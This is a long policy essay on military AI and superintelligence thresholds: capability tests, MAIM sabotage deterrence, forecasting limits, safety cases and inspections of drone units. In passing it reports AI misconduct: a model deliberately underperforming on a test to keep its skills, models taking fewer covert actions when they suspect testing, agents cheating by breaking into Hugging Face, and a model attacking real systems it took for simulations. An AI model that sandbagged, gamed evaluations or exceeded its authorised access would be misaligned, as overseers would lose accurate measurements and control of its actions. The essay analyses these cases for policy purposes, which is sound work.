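Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is in much the same position on computing power and self-sufficiency. Its place on the cybersecurity line is unknown because OpenAI rates only its own models, so the lack of a Critical label is no evidence that Opus 5.5 is less capable at hacking than Astra. The CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 doesn't settle the matter for Opus 5.5 either, since Opus 5.5 is a different model released three months later.

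Militaries have not adopted AI systems in order of ability. An earlier Claude model ranked targets for the Pentagon's Maven system. Opus 5.5 is more capable but may have fewer military uses, because an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence contracts. The small computer that steers a Ukrainian drone through the last part of its flight would fail every test of ability in the table, yet it does work that a pilot used to do.

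### Which thresholds track human dependence

The only direct way to measure how much a weapon depends on people is to audit the roles they fill. An AI system's intelligence, dangerous abilities and computing power are proxies, because they affect a weapon only if someone gives the system a role or the system takes one.

OpenAI's wording about human intervention is a better proxy than most because it describes work done with nobody present who could refuse. Its value depends on which part of the definition a model has met, so a company that announces a Critical model should say which part. Self-sufficiency directly tracks AI's dependence on humanity, but that dependence could last for decades after a particular weapon stopped needing its crew.

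For delegation and concentration, the audit is the best guide, even though it only measures changes that have already happened. Armies hand over jobs gradually, and most of the check that human operators provide may survive the first replacements, as in the earlier example of a hundred operators. A government that repeated the audit every year could notice the decline in time. For seizure, a test of hacking ability is more useful, if the testers run it against the defences of the weapon in question.

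An audit could also record whether a machine can do each job yet. Once a machine can do a job, a government has until the army gives it that job to decide whether to keep a person there.

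## Measuring the threshold, and the objection that it cannot be done

An auditor who counts a weapon's human roles doesn't have to measure how intelligent any AI system is. Most of the other thresholds do require a measurement of that kind, and critics object that nobody can make it well enough to act on. Their objection combines four complaints:

- Superintelligence has no agreed test.
- Tests reach their ceiling, and developers or the models themselves can game them.
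- Rival states cannot observe one another's progress.
- Nobody has a sound basis for the probability of an unprecedented event, such as AI causing human extinction.

How much each complaint matters depends on what the threshold is for. Observation is only a small problem for a law, because a government can order companies on its own territory to hand over a model. But a law fails if a court can't tell what it forbids or whether a company's test results are genuine. Governments negotiating a treaty can work around a poor definition by agreeing on a crude number, but the treaty fails if neither side can see whether the other is complying.

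A *threat* needs no agreement, since the state that makes it can draw the line wherever it likes. But the state must still notice a crossing in time, so a threat also fails without observation, and acting on a mistake may start a war. Doubts about probabilities weaken the case for measures that are justified only if the danger is fairly likely, most clearly an attack on another country, but they would not stop anyone from passing a law or signing a treaty.

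### What tests could measure in 2026

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by their "time horizon", the length of computing task at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures a task's length by estimating how long skilled people need to complete it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a figure of "at least 16 hours", and it warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Finding a model's horizon requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of them.

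Longer tasks take a lot of work to prepare. Timing three skilled people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 150 months of work. Meanwhile, a horizon that doubled every four months would grow from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, in just over a year. METR tried having models write new tests, but its staff considered none of the results useful.

A model that reaches a test's ceiling has passed every threshold below it. Lawmakers who required extra safeguards at a time horizon of eight hours could have applied their rule to Mythos Preview without knowing whether its true horizon was 16 hours or 60. The ceiling is a problem only for thresholds above it, such as superintelligence. The usual definition of superintelligence also leaves open how much better than people counts as "vastly" better and how many tasks count as "nearly all".

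Superhuman ability can sometimes be measured. Chess programs overtook the best human players decades ago, and people still rank them by having them play each other. Software can check a mathematical proof that no person would have found. These methods work because a game has a winner and a proof is either valid or not. Planning a war and winning an officer's trust have no such clear standard of success, so a human examiner would have to grade work better than his or her own.

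Scores can also be misleading. Some are too high because the model saw the answers in training or cheated, as OpenAI's agents tried to do when they broke into Hugging Face. Others are too low because the model deliberately underperformed. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that studies deception by AI, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test. The model scored 99 per cent when it had a reason to do well, and 34 per cent after reading that its developers would remove its arithmetic skill if it scored well.

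Models can often recognise a test even without such a warning. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 records, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the two kinds apart far better than chance, though not as well as people. The same year, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo found that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding a mistake, when they reasoned that they were probably in a test. All these models are obsolete, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests. Models can also mistake real situations for tests. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after persuading itself that they were simulated.

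A model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. If testers watch a model break into a well-defended network and rule out cheating, they know it has that ability. They learn much less from a failure, because the model may have held back or lacked the right tools. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training with better tools and further tuning, and MIRI points out that they don't fully foresee these gains.

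The first two complaints are therefore strong objections to a law that simply forbids "superintelligence", but weaker objections to one that imposes duties when a model demonstrates a particular dangerous ability. Even the second law would be unsafe if it treated a low score as proof that a model was harmless.

### The threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known proposal that depends on one state judging another's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues named it after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Because a superintelligence might produce weapons that neutralise a rival's nuclear forces, they expect that any great power would sabotage another's attempt to build one, and that the prospect of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying.

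The proposal arranges the possible attacks as a ladder. A state could begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage of a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The next step is missile strikes on data centres, and the last is threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each rung gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to explain in advance which projects would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone.

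Under MAIM, a state attacks in response to a rival's research, because of what the rival may soon be able to do, whereas under MAD it retaliates only after being attacked. A wrong estimate of a foreign laboratory's progress could therefore be enough to start a conflict under MAIM.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, criticise the proposal for blurring prediction and advice. A reader could accept the prediction that frightened governments will be tempted to attack each other's data centres and still think it unwise to base a policy on that temptation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two claims and notes that the targets would include energy infrastructure as well as computers.

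### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of the reasoning behind MAIM but doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough to make it work. His AI Frontiers article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons.

*Spies may watch the wrong things.* Chips, computing power and data centres are visible from outside, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, American analysts might mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

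*Progress may be too fast.* A laboratory could make a breakthrough and put it to use before a foreign intelligence agency had noticed it, checked its sources and briefed a president.

*There are many places to watch.* Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in Europe. China probably has an easier time watching its rival, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that is much freer to surveil its own people. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help with verification once development is more dispersed, but Arnold replies that those tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

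Monitoring a rival's AI laboratory is itself provocative. A spy who learns how close the laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how it got that far, so the laboratory's government can't easily tell monitoring from theft. Each side would also have a reason to spread false information to make itself look further behind than it is.

Fear of missing the other's breakthrough could lead both sides to strike early. If each side expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to success, it has a reason to attack sooner, even if neither is close.

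In 1949, American and British aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive particles that had drifted from the first Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. Superintelligence has no equivalent of the explosion or of the filters that picked up its traces, and even its makers may take a while to agree that they have built it.

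### Whether the threat would deter anyone

MIRI drew up seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. Others can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.

The remaining four concern the threat. The state making it must have both the means and the will to carry it out, the threatened damage must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's decisions must depend on what it stands to lose and gain.

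Hendrycks's example of a line is fully automated AI research, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". Current figures illustrate the problem with the first condition. OpenAI estimates that its agents already complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That share could rise to 99 per cent, and the research would still not be fully autonomous if a researcher signed off every experiment. A company whose staff had only nominal control could therefore stay on the permitted side of the line and gain nearly everything the line was meant to prevent.

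MIRI finds the argument about monitoring circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of an attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect one. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as other industries, until its rival opened the laboratories. MIRI says this appears to be unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist such blackmail.

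MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly, and both continue more slowly. The sample is small, and players in a game may be bolder than governments. But a few months' delay is unlikely to deter a state that expects superintelligence to bring permanent security.

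Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and judge four of them missing from MAIM: a clear red line, a visible attack, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful. A state might be unable to retaliate, its retaliation might fail, and people might lose control of the AI in a way they can't lose control of a warhead. They add that sabotage could provoke nuclear war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than sabotage an American project.

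Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, makes a related criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The first country to reach superintelligence might also be able to block the other's attack, which would give both a reason to hurry.

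Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields. That would make a red line harder to draw but also less necessary, because no single step would let one country dominate the rest. He would rather make society and its AI systems hard to disable. His forecast may be wrong, however, and he concedes that leaders who expected a sudden leap might attack even if none was coming.

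### The reply from the proposal's side

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that many of these dangers come with any race to superintelligence. Governments would spy on each other, misread what they found and consider an attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They add that an agreed escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections would make those reactions more predictable. This is fair, since Arnold's four problems would remain if states abandoned MAIM, but a government that has publicly threatened to attack may find it harder to wait for better evidence than one that has not.

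They also reject most comparisons with nuclear deterrence. MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, so it doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. It doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack either, because a laboratory that expects its project to fail is deterred whoever is responsible. These points answer two items on Wildeford and Delaney's list, but the victim of an anonymous attack might retaliate against the wrong country.

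On capability, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, because its supply chains are fragile. Mazarr's objection that there are hundreds of targets would matter most if developers could train a leading model across many small sites. Whether they could is an engineering question that tests could help answer.

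Their most interesting argument is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Judges also apply words such as "reasonable" every day without an exact definition. Talks could make a vague line clearer over time, and if they failed, the rival would learn from a first act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

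These examples show that people can respect a vague line, but they don't help much with detection. If somebody blacked out the American grid, everyone would know it had happened and could argue about whether it was bad enough to punish. A court hears witnesses before deciding whether a driver behaved reasonably. But a government may have no idea whether a foreign rival has automated its AI research, even when the rule against doing so is perfectly clear.

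Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond. They say most projections agree. MIRI thinks it could happen too fast for that. Nobody has observed such a recursion, so neither estimate has much evidence to support it.

Of the four complaints, these replies answer the one about observation least well. It is most damaging to a threat based on what a rival's AI can do, because outsiders see that least well. It is less damaging to a treaty that limits something visible, such as advanced chips or large data centres, and includes inspections both sides have accepted.

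### A worked example of false alarms

Even an accurate test could give poor grounds for an attack. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 of 200 AI projects have crossed a forbidden line, and that a test is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not a project has crossed it. The test would flag 9 of the 10 projects that had crossed the line and 19 of the 190 that had not. Only 9 of the 28 flagged projects, or about 32 per cent, would have crossed it.

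| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the line | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Did not cross it | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

A government that sabotaged every flagged project would stop nine guilty projects, attack 19 innocent ones, and miss one guilty one. On a simple calculation, this is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a guilty project is more than 19/9 times, or just over twice, the harm of a mistaken attack. A leader who believed that losing the race meant subjugation could easily convince himself that the benefit was that large, even though a mistaken attack might lead to nuclear war. The rival's leaders could make the same calculation about his projects.

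If the government only sends inspectors, the 19 mistakes cause some travel and irritation. Suppose the inspectors are also right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent of the first test's. They would confirm about 8 of the 9 guilty projects and wrongly accuse about 2 of the 19 innocent ones, so a project that failed both checks would be guilty about 81 per cent of the time. However, the second check also raises the number of guilty projects that escape from one to about two. It helps only if it relies on different evidence, because inspectors who merely counted the chips that had alarmed the spies would repeat the spies' mistakes.

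In reality, far fewer than 200 projects could plausibly be close to superintelligence, but states would check them repeatedly. If an agency tested 20 innocent projects every month and each result was independent, it would raise about 24 false alarms a year. In the original example, the test could wrongly flag only one of the 190 innocent projects if nine in ten flags were to be correct and it still caught 9 of the 10 guilty ones. Nothing in the record of testing suggests that a foreign intelligence agency could achieve that accuracy from outside a laboratory.

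The result also depends on how many projects have crossed the threshold. If only one of the 200 had, a flag would be right about 4 per cent of the time, and if 100 had, it would be right 90 per cent of the time. To interpret a flag, a government therefore needs to estimate how common crossings are, but until the first superintelligence exists, it would have no past crossings to base that estimate on.

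### Probabilities without precedent

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of such estimates. They focus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction and consider three ways to estimate it.

An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash by counting crashes among similar drivers. Humanity has never built a superintelligence, so there are no similar events to count. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike because they understand how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI would interact with companies, armies and governments. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it creates false precision.

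Forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

A good record on other questions can't easily settle who is right, because scoring rules barely distinguish between small probabilities. A common rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with zero as a perfect score. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 0.0001, while someone who gave it 0.01 per cent scores 0.00000001. The scores are practically the same, but the first forecaster thought the event a hundred times more likely. Showing which of them was better calibrated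 would take a very large number of comparable questions, and if extinction happened, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied the next month in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She defends probabilities for unique events as a complement to scenarios and other ways of thinking about the future. She also argues that they make forecasters accountable, because people can track who predicts AI progress well. Her point is good for questions that will be answered in a year or two, such as whether a model will complete a certain attack on a simulated network. It is weaker for extinction, since skill at short-term questions may not carry over.

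A better reply is to accept that the numbers are poor and work out what follows. Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, that uncertainty weakens the claims of both sides. If nobody can forecast the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI would make it worse, as they had suggested. Scepticism about *x-risk* forecasts also gives no reason to assume that the risk is near zero.

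*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* goes further, arguing that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. Readers can accept this without deciding whether the chance is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. They still have to judge that it is not far below 1 per cent, but that is easier than making an exact forecast.

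This reply works for modest precautions but not for drastic ones. Testing a model before release, or inspecting a data centre, is worth doing whether the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent or 10. Sabotage might prevent a catastrophe or start a war, and a tenfold error in the probability of either could reverse the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore still a reason not to attack a rival based on a forecast. It doesn't apply to abilities that testers can observe directly, so a government may have good grounds to act on what a model has already done.

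## Making policy without a measurement of superintelligence

A government can regulate a weapon, or the company that supplies its software, without knowing how intelligent the software is. It can name people who must authorise the weapon, supervise it or be able to stop it. It can require precautions whenever nobody can rule out a danger. Or it can make the developer show that a system is safe before anyone goes further with it. Some of these approaches depend on measurement more than others, and each can fail.

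### Keeping named people in charge

Amodei's essay of June 2026 calls for courts, legislatures and senior officials to oversee autonomous weapons, and suggests how they could do so. The courts or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch", developers could train the weapons to seek out legitimate oversight and respond to it, or both. Amodei would also ban the army, and ideally the police, from using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, but would not ban their use against foreign adversaries.

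An off switch held by a court would let someone outside the chain of command stop a weapon. It would work best against a long campaign. If a president kept armed drones over a city for weeks to frighten protesters, a judge could hear a complaint and ground them. But the judge would probably not learn of an attack until afterwards if the president used the drones to kill his opponents in a single evening.

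Drones that finish an attack without a radio link can't receive an order to stop. Designers could get around this by making each drone's permission to fire expire after 24 hours unless the panel renews it. The panel could then stop the fleet by withholding renewal. But an enemy who blocked the renewals could also disable the fleet in the middle of a war, so enemies would target any switch strong enough to restrain a president.

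Training weapons to recognise legitimate authority avoids the radio problem, but people disagree most about who is legitimate when the answer is most important. After a disputed election, two people might claim to be president, each supported by a court ruling. Soldiers would face the same confusion, but they might not all resolve it the same way, whereas copies of one model probably would.

The domestic ban is the easiest of these proposals to police, because anyone can see an armed drone over a crowd. It would also cover riots and protests, which the UN convention on conventional weapons leaves out. But the drones would still exist. A ruler who had 100,000 of them for use abroad could bring them home, and the ban would then depend on someone refusing to move, arm or launch them. A clear law would help that person by establishing that the order was illegal, but the law would achieve little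 if machines already did those jobs.

### Room for disobedience

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, describe the officer Petrov's report of a false alarm as disobedience within a system that favoured protocol. They ask whether military AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow similar disobedience. If a system is too risky to allow it, they say, people should question whether to build that system at all.

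Engineers designing such a system have to answer a version of this question when they decide what happens if an officer disagrees with the machine. The system could stop, it could record the objection and carry on, or it could pass the decision to someone else. Only stopping gives the officer a veto. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons already works this way. But a veto isn't always safe, because an officer who wrongly switched off a ship's defensive gun during a missile attack could lose the ship.

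Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that each country might insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control of their weapons, because fully autonomous systems that pursued military objectives without compassion might be worse than the other side's officers.

This argument is strong for nuclear weapons, because a false alarm in either country could lead to the other's destruction. It is weaker for drones in a war that has already begun. Ukraine would welcome a requirement that every Russian drone have its own pilot, but Russia would have no reason to agree unless Ukraine accepted the same limit and each could check that the other was complying.

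Missiles were easier to check than software is. Fujimoto and Benz recall that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for software. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

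### Acting on doubt

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused some of the work, tightened security and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

OpenAI reported the evidence 25 days later, on 1 September. Astra had achieved a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during it Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser. If OpenAI had waited for all this evidence before tightening its controls, Astra would have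 spent most of August under weaker ones.

One correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms would be correct, and false ones delay work and use computing power. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks, delayed other research, and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what it was monitoring. Some of this was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so it is unclear how much resulted from the doubt about Astra alone. The company also applies the principle on a smaller scale. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they receive a top-priority alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some of its customers' legitimate work, including work to defend computers against attack.

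Pausing work in response to alarms may be worthwhile even if most of them are false. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause costs $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage when the danger is real. Pausing then saves money on average whenever the chance of real danger is above 1 per cent. This calculation leaves out the effect on staff, who may look for a reason to dismiss the next alarm after stopping work 20 times for nothing.

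Acting on doubt lowers the standard of proof, but it still requires some measurement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the dangers the company tracks, including that the risk must be measurable. The doubt about Astra could end because OpenAI had defined Critical and had ways to test for it. If a law required a pause whenever nobody could rule out "superintelligence" but didn't define the term, a pause might never end.

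An army could adopt a similar rule and ground a drone fleet whenever its testers could not rule out that the software would change its own orders. That would be sensible in peacetime, but in a war an enemy could create the doubt by staging a break-in that left traces and did nothing else. Commanders would need a fallback that people could operate by hand, so that grounding the fleet did not leave the country undefended.

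### Making developers prove safety

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system. A case for a drone fleet might claim that no single person can order it to attack, and support this with wiring diagrams, staffing rules and the results of drills. A critic could challenge each piece of evidence separately.

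OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

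*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜, describes how the process is meant to work. The training team argues that it has trained the model to behave, contained it and monitored it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders review the result, and each can veto the training run. If a high-priority alert goes unanswered for too long, training stops automatically.

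Like the human roles around a weapon, each of these vetoes gives a particular person the power to stop something. The trigger for the process is also easy to observe, because a company knows when it is about to start or continue a training run. Nobody has to measure the model first to decide whether a safety case is due.

OpenAI's later proposal for limits on superintelligence differs because somebody must measure how close a model is to each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on a call by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to agree on shared measures of progress. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because the scores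 come from its internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

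A dissenting report should help with this, but only if its author can dissent without fear. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme, published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. But if former colleagues are now afraid to speak, the dismissals could discourage dissent whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Major Hering's fate probably made other launch officers more reluctant to speak up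 too.

Independent reviewers are a partial remedy. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

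Someone must also decide whether a case is good enough. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model if the independent tests he proposes show unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI also wants mandatory national requirements. But under OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, the federal evaluator's role would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

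For weapons, neither arrangement is enough, because the government is the customer. A defence ministry that judged the safety case for its own drone fleet would be much like a company that judged its own model. A legislature or court would be a better judge of whether the fleet could be used against citizens, though it would need expert staff with access to classified information. The developer also has an incentive not to disclose that its model would refuse unlawful orders, because the Pentagon might treat that as a reason to buy from someone else, as it did with Anthropic.

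OpenAI's guidelines cover less than this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how anyone uses the finished model. The reviews that OpenAI described in November cover release, but a government could not learn from either kind of review how many people could still stop a weapon that used the model.

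### Inspecting a drone unit

Suppose a law requires that at least three people each be able to prevent a drone unit from using force. An inspector can check this directly. She visits a unit with 40 staff and 300 drones, and the commander shows her a procedure in which 12 people act before an attack, including an intelligence officer, a lawyer, an operator and several mechanics.

She has the unit run the procedure on a range with unarmed drones instead of just writing down "12", and repeats it with a different person absent each time. When the lawyer stays away, the software marks the legal review as pending and the drones take off anyway. When a mechanic stays away, another does the work. The drones stay on the ground only when the commander, the launch operator or the armourer is missing.

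The unit passes because three people can each block an attack, which the inspector learned without asking how intelligent the software is. But if each person independently had a 5 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, these three would stop it only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for 12 people with a veto.

She has not learned whether the three would use their vetoes. Nominal control could survive most of her checks:

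| What she can verify | How nominal control could pass |
|---|---|
| The drones won't launch if a particular person is absent | That person attends and approves everything |
| Each approval took several minutes | The officer waits, then approves without reading |
| Officers can open the evidence behind a target | They have no time to do so in a real attack |
| Officers reject false targets planted in an exercise | They are more careful because they know she is there |
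| The drones return when the operator recalls them | Jamming would block the signal in combat |
| The unit's records show no punishment for refusing | The commander moves people who refuse to other jobs and gives another reason |

Surprise visits, private interviews and false targets planted on ordinary days would catch some of this. The unit could also replace the software the morning after she leaves. She could record a digital fingerprint of the program and compare it on her next visit, but the comparison would not reveal what the unit had run in between.

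Physical parts are harder than software to change unnoticed. Suppose each of 300 drones needs an arming plug that takes a person two minutes to fit. One person would need ten hours to arm the fleet, so a ruler who wanted it armed within half an hour would need about 20 willing people, however capable the software was. Robots might eventually fit the plugs, but an inspector could spot a robot more easily than a changed line of code.

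An inspector from a rival country would get much less access. Fujimoto and Benz propose that governments agree in advance which parts of a military AI system to share, such as its code, training data or logs, and use methods that protect the rest. They also suggest monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI. They expect computing power to indicate danger more reliably in military AI than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

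### Precaution, speed and cheating

One objection to precaution is that it can justify anything. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people can protect humanity more easily by identifying evils to avoid than by agreeing on the good they hope for. They think that fear of weapons beyond human control can help bring about rules. But a general may fear both a swarm he can't stop and a foreign swarm he can't counter. Jonas's advice doesn't give him a way to choose which fear to act on, and a frightening enough story could justify bombing another country's data centres.

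Doubt about whether a system is superintelligent should justify only limited precautions. Policymakers should state the danger each precaution addresses and the evidence that would end it, and the precaution should be easy to undo. Grounding a fleet for two weeks meets those conditions, but bombing a data centre does not. Even mild precautions can be badly chosen. Drawing on experience with Anthropic's own rules, Amodei warns that under a fixed list of requirements, 95 per cent of the effort would very likely go into things that turn out to matter little. He also warns that laws are harder to correct than company policies.

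Requiring people to take part in military decisions can also slow defence. Fujimoto and Benz expect military leaders to conclude that failing to adopt a faster AI system would be irresponsible. The leaders would sometimes be right, since nobody can approve each shot at an incoming missile. But most of the human roles that restrain a ruler come before any shot is fired. If three officers must agree on where a drone fleet may search before it takes off, an operation that took hours to prepare might start a few minutes later. A ban on domestic use does not slow the response to a foreign army. Delay matters most in attacks on targets that appear briefly, because the target could escape in those few minutes. A country that keeps the human requirement for these attacks accepts a military disadvantage.

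The last objection is that rivals may cheat. The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty banning biological weapons, which has never had a formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz think military AI would probably be even harder to verify, because software is intangible, changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. Inspections may also expose weaknesses to an enemy. Fujimoto and Benz answer that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is true but does not make cheating easier to detect.

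Some of the rules are worth having even if the other side cheats. If the law required many people to cooperate to carry out a drone attack, Americans would be safer from a future president who wanted to turn drones on them, whatever China did with its own drones. But when a rule makes a weapon slower or less effective against a foreign enemy, a government has good reason to demand proof that its rival is following the rule too.

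Such proof would have to come from negotiations, and the recent record is poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The United States and China do at least talk about AI. Their officials met in May, according to Kritski and Almeida, who say each country fears that its own restraint would help the other. In September the two governments agreed to start another dialogue, but it is unclear whether it has covered weapons.

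Even if the two countries couldn't agree on limits, they could usefully discuss how to handle accidents. Fujimoto and Benz cite the researcher Chris Meserole, who warned that if a military AI system caused an accident and another country took it for an attack, calming the situation would be exceedingly difficult. Governments usually settle such misunderstandings by explaining what went wrong. After an accident with an AI system, the country responsible might not know what went wrong, and could not promise that it wouldn't happen again. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want governments to agree, before deploying autonomous weapons, on how they would communicate after such an accident. Some of these weapons may already be in use in Ukraine, so that agreement may be overdue.
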